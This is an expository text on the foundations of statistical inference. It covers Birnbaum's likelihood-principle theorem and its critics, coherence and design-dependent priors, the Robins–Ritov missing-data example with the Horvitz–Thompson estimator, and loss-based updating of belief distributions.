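In 1962 Allan Birnbaum derived the likelihood principle from two premises that most statisticians accepted. One is conditionality, which David Cox had illustrated in 1958 with two measuring instruments. In Berger's version, an employee receives an instrument at random each day and knows which kind it is. New instruments have variance 1 and old ones have variance 3. The average variance over many days is 2, but it would be odd to report 2 for a measurement made with a new instrument. Weak conditionality is the general principle that if a fair coin unrelated to the parameter picks one of two experiments, the evidence is the same as if the chosen experiment had been the only one.

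The other premise is sufficiency. A summary of the data is sufficient if, given the summary, the probabilities of the remaining details do not depend on θ. When the number of trials is fixed at ten, the number of successes is sufficient, since every order with that many successes is equally likely whatever the value of θ. Under the sufficiency principle, two results of one experiment provide the same evidence if they have the same value of a sufficient summary.

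Now let a fair coin choose between the fixed and sequential designs. Seven successes and three failures has probability 60 θ⁷(1 − θ)³ by way of the fixed design and 18 θ⁷(1 − θ)³ by way of the sequential one. Given that one of these two results occurred, the chance that the design was fixed is 60/78, or 10/13, whatever θ is. So a summary that reports "seven and three" without naming the design, and reports every other result in full, is sufficient. The proof then has three steps:

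1. By conditionality, seven and three from the fixed design alone provides the same evidence as seven and three by way of the fixed design in the mixed experiment.
2. By sufficiency, that provides the same evidence as seven and three by way of the sequential design in the mixed experiment.
3. By conditionality, that provides the same evidence as seven and three from the sequential design alone.

The same argument applies to any two results with proportional likelihoods. In the mixed experiment, a statistician who reports 0.172 or 0.090 depending on the design violates the sufficiency principle, while one who reports the average, 0.131, in both cases violates the conditionality principle.

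### Objections to the proof

A strict frequentist can reject conditionality, because she cares only about how a procedure performs in repeated use. Peña and Berger defend the theorem in *A note on recent criticisms to Birnbaum's theorem* (2017), but they admit that rejecting conditionality is sometimes right. In their example, a factory checks its production line with whichever of two instruments is free and wants to control its overall rate of false alarms. It can catch more faults by choosing the two instruments' false-alarm rates jointly than by using the same rate for both.

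James Durbin proposed in 1970 that statisticians condition only on features of the data that remain in a minimal sufficient summary, which discards as much as possible without losing information about the parameter. This blocks the proof, because the summary "seven and three" omits which design was used. Berger and Wolpert reply that whether to condition on the instrument actually used would then depend on whether the unused instrument could have produced a matching likelihood.

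In *On the Birnbaum Argument for the Strong Likelihood Principle*, Mayo (2014) claims that a frequentist can accept both premises and still reject the conclusion. She takes sufficiency to govern calculations made within one experiment. Within the mixed experiment, both results have the averaged p-value of 0.131, so sufficiency holds. Conditionality then requires the statistician, once the design is known, to abandon that calculation and report 0.172 or 0.090. On this reading, step 2 equates two averaged inferences while steps 1 and 3 concern unaveraged ones, so the three steps together do not imply the conclusion.

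Peña and Berger answer that Mayo applies sufficiency to the output of a method, whereas Birnbaum applied it to the statistician's final report. Under his version, giving different final reports for two results with the same sufficient summary violates sufficiency, and the proof works. In *Rejoinder* (2014), Mayo denies that she altered any principle. I think Peña and Berger are right about the theorem, but a frequentist who reads sufficiency as Mayo does has no reason to accept Birnbaum's version of the premise.

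Michael Evans finds a missing hypothesis instead. His *Discussion of "On the Birnbaum Argument for the Strong Likelihood Principle"* (2014) treats each principle as a list of pairs of results that count as equivalent. The pair in Birnbaum's conclusion is on neither list and appears only when pairs are linked into a chain. Evans sees no good reason to accept every equivalence that such chains produce. He had already argued, in *What does the proof of Birnbaum's theorem prove?* (2013), that the result depends on a known flaw in the conditionality principle. In its broad form, the principle covers every ancillary statistic (any summary whose distribution does not depend on θ), and an experiment may have several that conflict.

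In Evans's example, θ is 1 or 2 and the data are a pair of numbers, each 1 or 2.

| Result | (1,1) | (1,2) | (2,1) | (2,2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability if θ = 1 | 2/12 | 2/12 | 4/12 | 4/12 |
| Probability if θ = 2 | 1/12 | 3/12 | 5/12 | 3/12 |

Each number is ancillary by itself. Suppose the result is (1,1) and the statistician estimates θ by the value with the higher likelihood, which is 1. If θ is 1, this method is right half the time among results whose first number is 1, but only a third of the time among results whose second number is 1. A frequentist has no clear way to choose between these figures, whereas the likelihood ratio is 2 whichever number the statistician conditions on.

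Peña and Berger reply that Birnbaum treated evidence as a function, which assigns one value to each result of each experiment. Two results that each equal a third in evidence then equal each other in evidence, so the chains need no further premise. Lincovil Curivil and Patriota (2026), in *Birnbaum's principles in Venn diagrams*, proved a version of this with the proof checker Lean, showing that for finite models the procedures that respect broad conditionality are exactly those that respect the likelihood principle. They say the remaining dispute is over whether conditioning should leave the evidence equal, since some authors think it refines the evidence. Greg Gandenberger (2015) gave a new proof that avoids some of the older objections to Birnbaum, though he urged caution in using such proofs against frequentist methods.

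Vos (2026), in *Strong Likelihood Principle*, disputes the conclusion without addressing the proof. He defines the likelihood as a function on a family of distributions, with θ only a label. On this definition, the fixed and sequential designs involve different families, so their likelihoods have different domains and cannot be proportional. He likens comparing them through θ to treating fifty Canadian dollars as fifty US dollars because the numbers match. The analogy fails for the example here, because θ is the success probability of the same kind of trial in both designs, as Berger and Wolpert's first condition requires. Vos suggests that "parameter principle" would be a more accurate name for the principle.

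### Priors chosen to suit the design

Expected-loss coherence does not by itself imply the likelihood principle, although coherence may offer a route to it that avoids these disputes. Expected-loss coherence restricts only the odds that someone posts across the results of one experiment. By Heath and Sudderth's theorem, she may use any proper prior, and the definition doesn't require her to use the same prior for another experiment.

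Jeffreys's rule makes the prior depend on the design of the experiment. It sets the prior density proportional to the square root of the Fisher information, a measure of how much an experiment can be expected to reveal about θ. That expectation is an average over all possible results, including those that never occur.

| | Ten fixed trials | Until the third failure |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher information | 10/[θ(1 − θ)] | 3/[θ(1 − θ)²] |
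| Prior proportional to | θ^(−1/2) (1 − θ)^(−1/2) | θ^(−1/2) (1 − θ)^(−1) |
| Posterior mean after seven and three | 7.5/11 ≈ 0.682 | 7.5/10.5 ≈ 0.714 |
| Posterior probability that θ ≤ 1/2 | 0.102 | 0.070 |

The two analysts have proportional likelihoods but different posteriors, so they violate the likelihood principle. Mayo quotes objective Bayesians who accept that some such violations are unavoidable.

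The second prior is improper, because its mass near θ = 1 is infinite, but proper priors can produce the same violation. The earlier coin has a 0.8 chance of a 1 under hypothesis A and a 0.3 chance under hypothesis B. If a 1 counts as a success, seven successes and three failures multiply the odds on A by (8/3)⁷ × (2/7)³, or about 22.4. Suppose the observer gives A a prior of 0.5 when the design is fixed and 0.2 when it is sequential. After seven successes and three failures, her probability for A is 0.957 in the fixed design and 0.848 in the sequential one. Her odds in each experiment come from a proper prior, so no gambler confined to one experiment can expect to profit under both hypotheses.

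### Choosing the design by a coin toss

A gambler can exploit her if both designs belong to one experiment. Suppose a fair toss, unrelated to A and B, picks the design, and she posts the same odds as before. Berger and Wolpert give the betting system. After seven and three in the fixed design, the gambler sells her three tickets on A at 95.7 cents each. After seven and three in the sequential design, he buys ten at 84.8 cents each. The first result is 10/3 times as probable as the second under either hypothesis, so on average he buys as many tickets as he sells, the payoffs cancel, and he keeps the difference in price. His expected gain is about 3.3 cents a round if A is true and 0.15 cents if B is true, so her odds fail expected-loss coherence.

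The general result for finitely many parameter values follows from the theorem on posted odds. In the mixed experiment, a result consists of a design and its data. Write f₁(x; θ) and f₂(y; θ) for the probabilities of x in the first design and y in the second. Their probabilities in the mixed experiment are half of these. If the odds are coherent, a single prior π produces all of them, so

q(θ | first design, x) = ½ f₁(x; θ) π(θ) / [sum over θ′ of ½ f₁(x; θ′) π(θ′)],

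and the same formula with f₂ and y gives the odds after the second design. If f₁(x; θ) = c f₂(y; θ) at every θ, the constant c cancels and the two posteriors are equal. Within the mixed experiment, coherence therefore implies the likelihood principle.

The formula requires the denominators to be positive. Heath and Sudderth's definition does not constrain the odds after results that have probability zero under the prior, as with the coin that may always land 1. Cornfield's stricter definition constrains the odds in these cases too.

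When θ can take infinitely many values, the gambler's expected gain may shrink towards zero. In the trials with unknown θ, this happens as θ approaches 0 or 1, because seven and three then almost never occurs. Berger and Wolpert call odds that lose in this way weakly incoherent. The gambler can do better against the two Jeffreys posteriors by adding small bets in the fixed design that θ is near 0 after ten failures and near 1 after ten successes. If the main bet is large enough, his total expected gain exceeds a fixed positive amount at every θ.

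A similar argument applies to estimates and doesn't involve betting. Someone who estimates θ as 0.682 or 0.714, depending on the design, could instead report the weighted average, (10 × 0.682 + 3 × 0.714)/13, or about 0.689, under either design. Berger and Wolpert show that this lowers the expected squared error at every θ.

The toss must also be unrelated to the parameter. Suppose the observer thinks an experimenter with inside knowledge chooses the fixed design with probability 5/7 if A is true and 5/13 if B is true. If her prior for A is 0.35, learning that the design is fixed raises her probability for A to 0.5, and learning that it is sequential lowers it to 0.2. The prices of 0.957 and 0.848 are then coherent, because the choice of design is evidence about the parameter.

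Extending the result beyond the mixed experiment requires assuming that the observer posts the same odds after each result as she would if the chosen design had been the only one. This is Birnbaum's conditionality premise, and coherence does not imply it. A follower of Jeffreys's rule could compute a new prior for the mixed experiment from the average of the two Fisher informations. Her posterior after seven successes and three failures would then be the same for both designs, with a mean between the values of 0.682 and 0.714 that the two designs give separately. She would obey the likelihood principle within the mixed experiment but violate it between that experiment and either design alone. The coherence argument therefore replaces Birnbaum's sufficiency premise but still needs conditionality. It also does not apply to a frequentist who reports p-values, since she never offers them as betting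 odds.

The case is stronger for someone who has an opinion about the parameter before she learns the design. If she regards the toss as unrelated to A, her price for A conditional on either design must equal her present price. If she plans to move to 0.5 on hearing "fixed" and 0.2 on hearing "sequential", the Lewis–Teller bookmaker can make her lose for certain. Evans, who favours proper priors, holds that a form of the likelihood principle follows directly from conditioning, without Birnbaum's theorem. That is correct for a person whose prior does not change with the design. She must then accept the principle even in cases like the missing-data problem of Robins and Wasserman, where she has to ignore sampling probabilities she knows.

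## Robins and Wasserman on coherent inference that performs badly

In 2000 the statisticians James Robins and Larry Wasserman published *Conditioning, Likelihood, and Coherence*, a review of foundational ideas, in the *Journal of the American Statistical Association*. According to *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015), they noted that the likelihood principle can conflict severely with frequentist performance, meaning how well a method does over repeated samples. Robins and Ritov (1997) had introduced the example behind this claim, in which every procedure that performs well must violate the principle, in *Toward a curse of dimensionality appropriate (CODA) asymptotic theory for semi-parametric models*. Robins, Hernán and Wasserman (2014), in *On Bayesian estimation of marginal structural models*, say that the 1997 paper, the 2000 review and a 2012 reply to the economist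 Christopher Sims make much the same argument.

The example bears on all three subjects in the review's title, because a person who conditions on her data, obeys the likelihood principle and offers coherent odds can still be confident in a wrong conclusion.

### Measuring an outcome by the toss of a biased coin

*Robins and Wasserman Respond to a Nobel Prize Winner* (2012) gives a simple version. A researcher wants to know what share of a population has some property, Y = 1. For each of n people, she knows a set of covariates X, such as age and medical history, each rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. There might be 1,000 people and 100,000 covariates.

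Measuring Y is expensive, so the statistician flips a biased coin to decide whether to do it. The coin lands R = 1 with probability π(X), and she sees Y only in that case. She designed the function π, so she knows its value for every x, and she made sure it is never below some positive number δ. Given X, the coin flip is independent of Y. She also knows that the covariates are uniformly distributed.

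The only unknown is the function θ(x), the probability that Y = 1 for a person with covariates x. The target is the average of θ over the whole covariate space,

ψ = P(Y = 1) = ∫ θ(x) dx.

Randomised trials have the same structure. *Nonparametric identification is not enough, but randomized controlled trials are* (2021) emphasises that the researcher knows these probabilities because the experimental design fixes them.

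Survey statisticians have a standard estimator for this problem, the Horvitz–Thompson estimator:

ψ̂ = (1/n) × sum over i of R_i Y_i / π(X_i).

A positive result from someone who had a 50% chance of being measured counts as two, to make up for a similar person who was not measured. For a person with covariates x, the expected value of RY/π(x) is π(x)θ(x)/π(x) = θ(x). Averaging over x gives ψ, so the estimator is unbiased whatever θ is.

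It also comes with a guaranteed interval. Each term in the sum lies between 0 and 1/δ. Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound for averages of independent bounded quantities, says that the estimate misses ψ by more than ε with probability at most 2 exp(−2nδ²ε²). Setting this equal to α and solving gives

ε = √( log(2/α) / (2nδ²) ).

With n = 1,000, δ = 0.5 and α = 0.05, ε is √(3.689/500), or about 0.086. The interval ψ̂ ± 0.086 therefore contains ψ with probability at least 95% for every possible θ, regardless of the number of covariates.

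Robins and Wasserman admit that the plain estimator can exceed 1, uses the covariates only through π, and can be very inefficient. They recommend improved versions, including one that fits a regression for Y with 1/π(x) as a predictor.

### A posterior without the sampling probabilities

Now suppose that the researcher is a Bayesian with a prior over the function θ. For one person, the probability of the observed coin and outcome is

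π(x)^r (1 − π(x))^(1−r) × θ(x)^(ry) (1 − θ(x))^(r(1−y)).

The first two factors are known numbers that do not involve θ, so they cancel in Bayes' formula. The likelihood reduces to

L(θ) ∝ product over measured people of θ(X_i)^(Y_i) (1 − θ(X_i))^(1−Y_i).

People whose coins landed 0 contribute nothing. If her prior for θ does not depend on π, neither does her posterior, even though she knows π exactly.

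The likelihood also carries almost no information about ψ. Suppose we divide the covariate space into small cells and treat θ as constant within each. Splitting each of the 100,000 covariates in half gives 2^100,000 cells, so nearly all of them contain nobody. Even with only a million cells and independent uniform priors on their rates, the 500 or so people she measures can shift her expected value of ψ by at most 0.0001. Her prior for ψ has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.0003, and her posterior is practically the same, so if the true value is 0.8, she will remain almost certain that it is close to 0.5.

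Few Bayesians would choose that prior, because it is vague about each cell but nearly certain about the average. A better prior lets the cells share an unknown overall rate, which a Bayesian can learn from the people she measures. Her posterior for ψ then centres on the share of positives among them. Robins and Wasserman note that a prior of this kind works when π is 1/2 everywhere, as William Ericson showed in 1969. When π varies with θ, the measured people are not representative, and her posterior centres on the wrong value.

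### The Robins–Ritov theorem

Robins and Ritov proved that no estimator that ignores π can be uniformly consistent. A consistent estimator converges to the truth as the sample grows. It is uniformly consistent if, for any desired accuracy, the same sample size is enough for every possible θ and π. Without uniformity, consistency doesn't guarantee any particular accuracy at a given sample size, such as 1,000.

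Ritov, Bickel and colleagues (2012), in *The Bayesian Analysis of Complex, High-Dimensional Models*, give a short proof that needs only one covariate. Cut the interval from 0 to 1 into far more pieces than there are people, say a billion pieces for 1,000 people, so that almost certainly no two people fall into the same piece. In one half of each piece π is 3/4, and in the other half it is 1/4. Which half comes first varies irregularly from piece to piece. Now compare two possibilities for θ:

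- θ is 5/8 everywhere, so ψ = 5/8.
- θ equals π everywhere, so it is 3/4 on half of the interval and 1/4 on the other half, and ψ = 1/2.

Someone who does not use π cannot tell which half of a piece a person is in, so under either possibility the chance of measuring that person is 1/2. Under the first, a measured person is positive with probability 5/8. Under the second, the probability is the average of π² divided by the average of π, which is (5/16)/(1/2), or 5/8 again. The data have the same distribution in both cases, so any estimator that ignores π behaves identically. The two values of ψ differ by 1/8, so in at least one case the estimator must miss by 1/16 or more at least half the time. More data does not help, because for every sample size there is a finer division of the interval.

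The Horvitz–Thompson estimator tells the two cases apart easily. These are the typical results for 1,000 people:

| | θ = 5/8 everywhere | θ = π |
|---|---|---|
| Positive among the 375 measured where π = 3/4 | 62.5% | 75% |
| Positive among the 125 measured where π = 1/4 | 62.5% | 25% |
| Positive among all 500 measured | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| Horvitz–Thompson estimate | 0.625 | 0.500 |
| True ψ | 0.625 | 0.500 |

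The standard error of the Horvitz–Thompson estimate is about 0.036 in the first case and 0.027 in the second. The Bayesian whose prior gives the cells a shared rate reports about 0.625 ± 0.022 in both cases. When θ = π, her 95% interval runs from about 0.58 to 0.67, and the true value is nearly six standard deviations from her estimate.

The theorem counts against Bayesians in particular only because π is known. Robins and Ritov showed that no uniformly consistent estimator exists when π is unknown, as it is in most observational studies. A frequentist who must estimate π from the data cannot distinguish the two cases either.

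### What coherence leaves open

The Bayesian in the table has a proper prior and conditions on everything she observed, so her odds are coherent in Heath and Sudderth's sense. She reaches the same posterior whatever the order of the data, and she obeys the likelihood principle. Yet if θ = π, she will sell a $1 ticket on "ψ is below 0.55" for less than a cent, and the buyer will collect the dollar. This is consistent with Heath and Sudderth's theorem because the buyer loses his stake at other values of θ, which have nearly all the probability under her prior.

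Robins and Ritov studied a statistician who analyses many randomised trials over her lifetime and always ignores the randomisation probabilities. They showed that her 95% intervals cannot both shrink as trials get larger and be guaranteed to contain the truth at least 95% of the time, on average over all those trials. Intervals that use the probabilities can do both.

A Bayesian can answer that she does not expect to meet such a θ, and a theorem supports her. Ritov and colleagues extended a classical result of Joseph Doob to prove that if some estimator converges to the target uniformly at the usual 1/√n rate, then the posterior also converges to the target at that rate for a set of parameter values to which her prior assigns probability 1.

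Robins and Wasserman think the theorem offers little reassurance in high dimensions, because a convenient prior can give almost no probability to parameter values that nobody meant to exclude. Suppose a statistician has k unknown parameters and uses a prior that treats them as draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and unknown spread. Some parameter vectors have lighter tails than a normal distribution, meaning that the average fourth power of the deviations is less than 2.5 times the square of the variance (for a normal distribution the factor is 3). Parameters spread evenly over an interval are an example. The prior gives the set of these vectors a probability of 0.82 when k = 5, about 0.27 when k = 50, 0.0025 when k = 500 and a negligible probability when k = 5,000, even though the statistician may have no opinion about tails.

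### Ancillarity paradoxes

Robins and Wasserman relate the example to two earlier paradoxes about ancillary statistics. Under the conditionality principle, a statistician treats these statistics as fixed once she has seen them.

Lawrence Brown found in 1990 that conditioning on an ancillary statistic can make an inferior estimator seem impossible to improve. In his regression problem, Y depends linearly on several covariates, and the target is the intercept. The covariates are drawn from a known normal distribution with mean zero, so they are ancillary. The ordinary least-squares estimate of the intercept is admissible under squared error if the statistician treats the covariates as fixed, but inadmissible if she averages over their random draws and there are two or more of them.

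Dean Foster and Edward George published a simpler paradox of this kind in 1996. Suppose there are ten unknown means, each with one normal observation of variance 1, and a fair ten-sided die picks which mean to estimate. If the die picks the third, the third observation is an admissible estimate. But before the roll, the risk is the average of ten risks. By Charles Stein's result on three or more means, an estimator that shrinks all ten observations towards zero then has a lower average risk for every set of means. If all the means are zero, its risk is 0.2 instead of 1.

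In the missing-data problem, the covariates and the coin tosses are jointly ancillary, because their distribution depends only on π and the uniform distribution of X. Conditional on their observed values, θ could be anything in the cells where no one was measured, so no estimate of ψ is guaranteed to be accurate. The Horvitz–Thompson guarantee holds only on average over the samples that could have been drawn. All three problems therefore show a conflict between conditioning on an ancillary and performing well on average over it.

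A proper prior protects a Bayesian from the die problem, though not from the problem in the Robins–Ritov example. Her posterior mean for the chosen parameter minimises her expected loss whether the die is fair or always lands on three, and it is admissible either way. Only someone who uses the raw observation, or the flat prior that leads to it, has to choose between the two verdicts on admissibility.

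### Should her beliefs about θ depend on π?

The Bayesian can avoid this problem by using a prior for θ that depends on π, but Robins and Wasserman find such a prior contrived. Ritov and colleagues describe a university that surveys a sample of its students, using everything it knows about them to choose whom to sample. The statistician wants to know only what share of the students are firstborn children. Once she has formed an opinion about that share, learning the sampling probabilities π gives her no reason to change it.

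If the designer knows something relevant, the choice of π is evidence about θ. Robins and Ritov showed that, under certain conditions, once a Bayesian has asked the designer for an honest opinion about θ, learning π gives her no further information. She can treat θ and π as independent even if she is certain that both rise with age, because independence means only that learning π would not change her beliefs about θ.

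Harmeling and Toussaint objected in 2007 that if θ and π are independent, they are very unlikely to be strongly correlated by chance. Ritov and colleagues reply that two independent quantities are often strongly correlated when each varies gradually. For example, two unrelated random walks usually are, because each tends to drift in one direction for long stretches.

They tested the point with a related problem, in which a Bayesian estimates the total of many unknown values and ignores the rule that decided how many observations each value received. The unknown values came from one picture and the numbers of observations from an unrelated one. Over 500 simulations, the typical error was 0.05 for the Bayesian estimate and 0.009 for the simple frequentist one. When every value had the same number of observations, the errors were 0.0071 and 0.0072, respectively.

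This reply also gives the Bayesian a reason to change her prior, which should leave room for chance alignments between θ and π if they are common. Suppose the researcher in the table gives 1% probability to the hypothesis that the rate of positives differs between people with π = 3/4 and people with π = 1/4, with a uniform prior on each rate. When θ = π, the data favour that hypothesis by a factor of more than 10²⁰, and her estimate of ψ moves to about 0.5. Her prior now depends on π, but only because she admits that she might be wrong about independence. A Bayesian who is certain of independence cannot learn that θ and π are related from any amount of such data.

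### Priors and data tailored to the target

Deliberate constructions go further and reproduce the Horvitz–Thompson estimate. Ritov and colleagues examine a prior in which the expected rate in cell i is

p_i = exp(τ/π_i) / (1 + exp(τ/π_i)),

with a single unknown number τ. The derivative of p_i with respect to τ is p_i(1 − p_i)/π_i. The value of τ that fits the data best therefore satisfies

sum over measured people of (Y_i − p_i)/π_i = 0,

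and this equation makes the Bayesian estimate of ψ agree with Horvitz–Thompson to within an error of order 1/√n. The same posterior can be badly wrong about other questions, such as the rate of positives among people with high sampling probabilities. A Bayesian estimator that L. Li proposed in 2010 has a different weakness. In general it is consistent only if measured people have the same rate of positives as everyone else.

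Sims instead suggested replacing each person's data with the single number Z = RY/π(X) and building a Bayesian model for Z. The mean of Z is ψ, so the posterior for ψ behaves like the Horvitz–Thompson estimate. Robins and Wasserman agree that both methods work but call the success "a Pyrrhic victory". They find it odd for a Bayesian to discard data, and Sims's method uses π only because Z contains it. They call such manoeuvres "frequentist pursuit" and ask why anyone who wants frequentist guarantees would not simply use the frequentist estimator.

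Ritov (2025) develops the complaint in *From Thomas Bayes to Big Data*. He accepts the theorems that connect admissible procedures with priors, but the prior they supply depends on the loss function and the target. A statistician who asks two questions of one data set may therefore need two priors, and they can't both be her beliefs about the same unknown. Ritov and colleagues also studied a model with infinitely many unknown means, each observed with noise. They proved that for every prior that respects the assumed limits on the means, there is some weighted sum of the means whose Bayesian estimate converges more slowly than the same weighted sum of the observations.

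This objection is damaging for someone who defends Bayesian inference as the only rational expression of belief. It matters less to an analyst who has one question and chooses a prior to answer it well without claiming to believe that prior, and her odds are still coherent.

### Smoothness

Sims also observed that the Bayesian learns nothing because the model allows θ to change arbitrarily between neighbouring points. If her prior makes θ smooth, she can learn about similar people from each person measured, which works well when there are few covariates. Ritov and colleagues say that if θ belongs to a smooth family with a limited number of parameters, the Bayesian estimate is better than the Horvitz–Thompson estimate.

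Robins and Wasserman reply that assuming θ is smooth helps little when there are many covariates, because nobody has close neighbours. Ritov illustrates this with a million random points in a 100-dimensional ball of radius 1. Almost certainly no two of them are within 0.7 of each other, so even a fairly smooth function can take unrelated values at all of them. To share information across such gaps, the prior has to make θ extremely smooth, which introduces a large bias if the true function is not. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the researcher knows about θ, and the data will seldom show that the smoothness assumption is wrong.

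### Using the posterior as a forecast

Dan Simpson's *On that example of Robins and Ritov* (2022) defends Bayesian inference differently. He accepts the theorem but denies that a committed Bayesian must stop at the posterior for θ. In his view, parameters are fictions for describing data, and linking them to a population always takes extra information, which the known sampling scheme provides in this example.

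His version has many groups with unknown means and normal data. He updates each group's mean by Bayes' rule, and groups without data keep their prior mean of zero. He then imagines drawing a very large new sample from this fitted model, using the known sampling probabilities to decide whom to measure. The fraction measured in each group equals its sampling probability, so dividing the measured counts by those probabilities recovers the group sizes. He then replaces the imagined counts with the counts in the actual data. When the prior is vague, the result is the Horvitz–Thompson estimate with a little shrinkage towards zero.

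Suppose there are a million groups, all with a true mean of 1, and 500 people are measured. Under Simpson's prior, the posterior expectation of the population mean is about 500/1,000,000, or 0.0005, and imagining further samples from the fitted model does not change it. Inserting the actual counts in the last step moves the estimate to about 1. This estimate is good, but conditioning did not produce it. Simpson allows that the question he answers may not be a Bayesian one, and that the non-Bayesian solution is far easier to find. His defence does show that a posterior for θ can help produce a reliable estimate without being the final answer.

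Recent Bayesian work on missing data takes a similar view. *Robust Semiparametric Inference for Bayesian Additive Regression Trees* (2025) predicts the outcome with a flexible model that adds up many small decision trees, then corrects the resulting posterior using π, the probability of observing each person's outcome. The analyst can use a preliminary estimate of π, an approach related to 2020 work by Kolyan Ray and Aad van der Vaart, or give π its own independent prior and carry the uncertainty through to the corrected posterior. Either way, π enters the analysis although it cancels from the likelihood for θ. Heath and Sudderth's theorem then no longer guarantees that the analyst's odds are coherent, because the corrected distribution may not be the posterior of any prior.

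## Deriving an update from a loss function

In Robins and Wasserman's example, a Bayesian wanted to estimate a single average, but Bayes' rule required her to have a prior over a function of 100,000 covariates. Bissiri and colleagues start from a milder and much more common form of this difficulty, in which an analyst wants to know one feature of a population and has no credible model of the rest.

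### Beliefs about a median

Suppose an analyst wants to know the median income in a town. Five people report incomes of $10,000, $20,000, $30,000, $40,000 and $1,000,000. In a normal model the median equals the mean, so with a vague prior she will conclude that the median is near $220,000, although the middle reported income is $30,000. A model with a long upper tail would do better, but she would then need a prior for the shape of the tail, and her answer about the median would depend on that prior.

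Bissiri and colleagues instead define the quantity of interest by a loss function. The median is the value of θ with the smallest expected distance |θ − x| from a randomly chosen member of the population. A small step upwards takes θ further from everyone below it and closer to everyone above it, so no step helps once half the population is on each side. In general, the target θ₀ is the value that minimises

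L(θ) = ∫ ℓ(θ, x) dF₀(x),

where F₀ is the unknown distribution of the population. Squared distance gives the mean. The target exists whether or not anyone has a correct model of F₀, and the analyst's prior expresses her opinion about where it lies.

The same idea works for the missing-data problem. Sims computed a single number for each person, and the squared distance from that number is a loss whose target is the population average.

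Bissiri and colleagues also apply their method to problems where a full model would be burdensome. In one, they studied which genetic markers affect survival in 918 patients with colon cancer. A full Bayesian model would also have to describe how the risk common to all patients changes over time. They instead used the negative logarithm of David Cox's partial likelihood as their loss, which depends only on the order in which events happen to patients. They also grouped 16 southern US states by their Republican vote in presidential elections from 1900 to 1968. The sum of squared distances from each group's average is a natural loss for a grouping, even though a grouping does not by itself give a probability distribution for votes.

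### A loss for whole belief distributions

Bissiri and colleagues treat the choice of a new belief distribution as a decision. Call a candidate distribution ν. If the analyst knew F₀, she would prefer the candidate with the lowest average value of L(θ), and the best candidate would put all its probability on θ₀. Since she knows only her prior π and the observation x, she scores each candidate by

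total loss(ν) = sum over θ of ν(θ) ℓ(θ, x) + D(ν, π).

The first term is the expected loss under ν, which is high if ν favours values that fit the observation badly. The second is a divergence, a measure of how far ν is from the prior. Bissiri and colleagues add the two terms because they regard the data as independent of the information behind the prior. For D they use the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

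KL(ν, π) = sum over θ of ν(θ) log(ν(θ)/π(θ)),

which is zero if ν equals π and positive otherwise.

Suppose the median must be 0, 1 or 2, the prior gives each value probability 1/3, and the first observation is 0. The absolute losses of the three values are 0, 1 and 2.

| Candidate for (0, 1, 2) | Expected loss | Divergence from prior | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the prior | 1.000 | 0 | 1.000 |
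| Put everything on 0 | 0 | 1.099 | 1.099 |
| (0.665, 0.245, 0.090) | 0.425 | 0.266 | 0.691 |

The last candidate comes from the exponential formula, and no other distribution has a lower total loss. To prove this in general, let Z be the sum over θ of π(θ) exp(−ℓ(θ, x)), and let

ν*(θ) = π(θ) exp(−ℓ(θ, x)) / Z.

Taking logarithms gives ℓ(θ, x) = log π(θ) − log ν*(θ) − log Z. If we substitute this into the total loss, the terms in log π(θ) cancel, leaving

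total loss(ν) = KL(ν, ν*) − log Z.

Only the first term depends on ν, so it remains to show that this divergence is smallest when ν = ν*. Since log t is at most t − 1, with equality only at t = 1,

−KL(ν, ν*) = sum of ν(θ) log(ν*(θ)/ν(θ)) ≤ sum of ν(θ) [ν*(θ)/ν(θ) − 1] ≤ 0.

The divergence is therefore never negative, and it is zero only if ν = ν*. The lowest possible total loss is −log Z, which is 0.691 in the example.

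The proof requires Z to be finite and positive, which is guaranteed if the prior is proper and the loss is finite and never negative. Bissiri and Walker (2012), in *Converting information into probability measures with the Kullback–Leibler divergence*, prove that if Z is infinite there is no best distribution, because the total loss has no lower bound across candidate distributions.

### The log-likelihood as a loss

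If the analyst trusts a model f(x; θ) and uses the loss −log f(x; θ), then exp(−ℓ) is the likelihood and Z is the marginal probability m(x), so the formula reduces to Bayes' rule.

Bissiri and Walker defend this loss by citing results that the logarithmic score is the only smooth score that is both proper and local. A local score depends only on the probability a person gave to what happened. The accuracy arguments for conditioning also used proper scores.

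Even if the model is wrong, the logarithmic loss targets the θ for which f(x; θ) has the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution. A Bayesian can therefore treat her posterior as an opinion about this best-fitting parameter without believing the model. But the best-fitting parameter may not be the one she wants. For a normal model of incomes, it is the population mean, so more data will not lead her to the median.

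Sometimes a loss-based update gives the same numbers as Bayes' rule under a model the analyst never adopted. For example, exp(−|θ − x|) is proportional to the density of a Laplace distribution, which peaks sharply at θ and falls off exponentially on both sides. If someone believes that incomes follow this distribution, with its spread fixed at the matching value, Bayes' rule gives them exactly the loss-based distribution for the median.

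### Order coherence in the median example

Write ψ(ℓ, π) for the belief distribution that results from updating π with the loss ℓ, and write ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ for the losses from two observations. Order coherence is the equation

ψ(ℓ₂, ψ(ℓ₁, π)) = ψ(ℓ₁ + ℓ₂, π).

The exponential formula satisfies it because both sides are proportional to π(θ) exp(−ℓ₁(θ)) exp(−ℓ₂(θ)).

Suppose the second observation in the median example is 1. Its losses for the medians 0, 1 and 2 are 1, 0 and 1, so the total losses are 1, 1 and 3. Updating on both observations at once gives weights proportional to e⁻¹, e⁻¹ and e⁻³, or (0.468, 0.468, 0.063). Starting from the distribution (0.665, 0.245, 0.090) and updating on the 1 gives the same result.

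Now replace the Kullback–Leibler divergence with the penalty

D(ν, π) = ½ × sum over θ of (ν(θ) − π(θ))²/π(θ),

which is half of what statisticians call the chi-squared distance. As long as no probability reaches zero, the minimiser is

ν(θ) = π(θ) × (1 + average loss under π − ℓ(θ, x)).

After an observation of 0, the average loss is 1 and the new distribution is (2/3, 1/3, 0). After a second observation of 1, the average loss under that distribution is 2/3 and the distribution becomes (4/9, 5/9, 0). If the analyst takes both observations together, the formula gives a median of 2 a probability of −1/9. The true minimiser is (1/2, 1/2, 0).

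| Penalty | After 0 | After 0, then 1 | After 0 and 1 together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kullback–Leibler | (0.665, 0.245, 0.090) | (0.468, 0.468, 0.063) | (0.468, 0.468, 0.063) |
| Half chi-squared | (0.667, 0.333, 0) | (0.444, 0.556, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |

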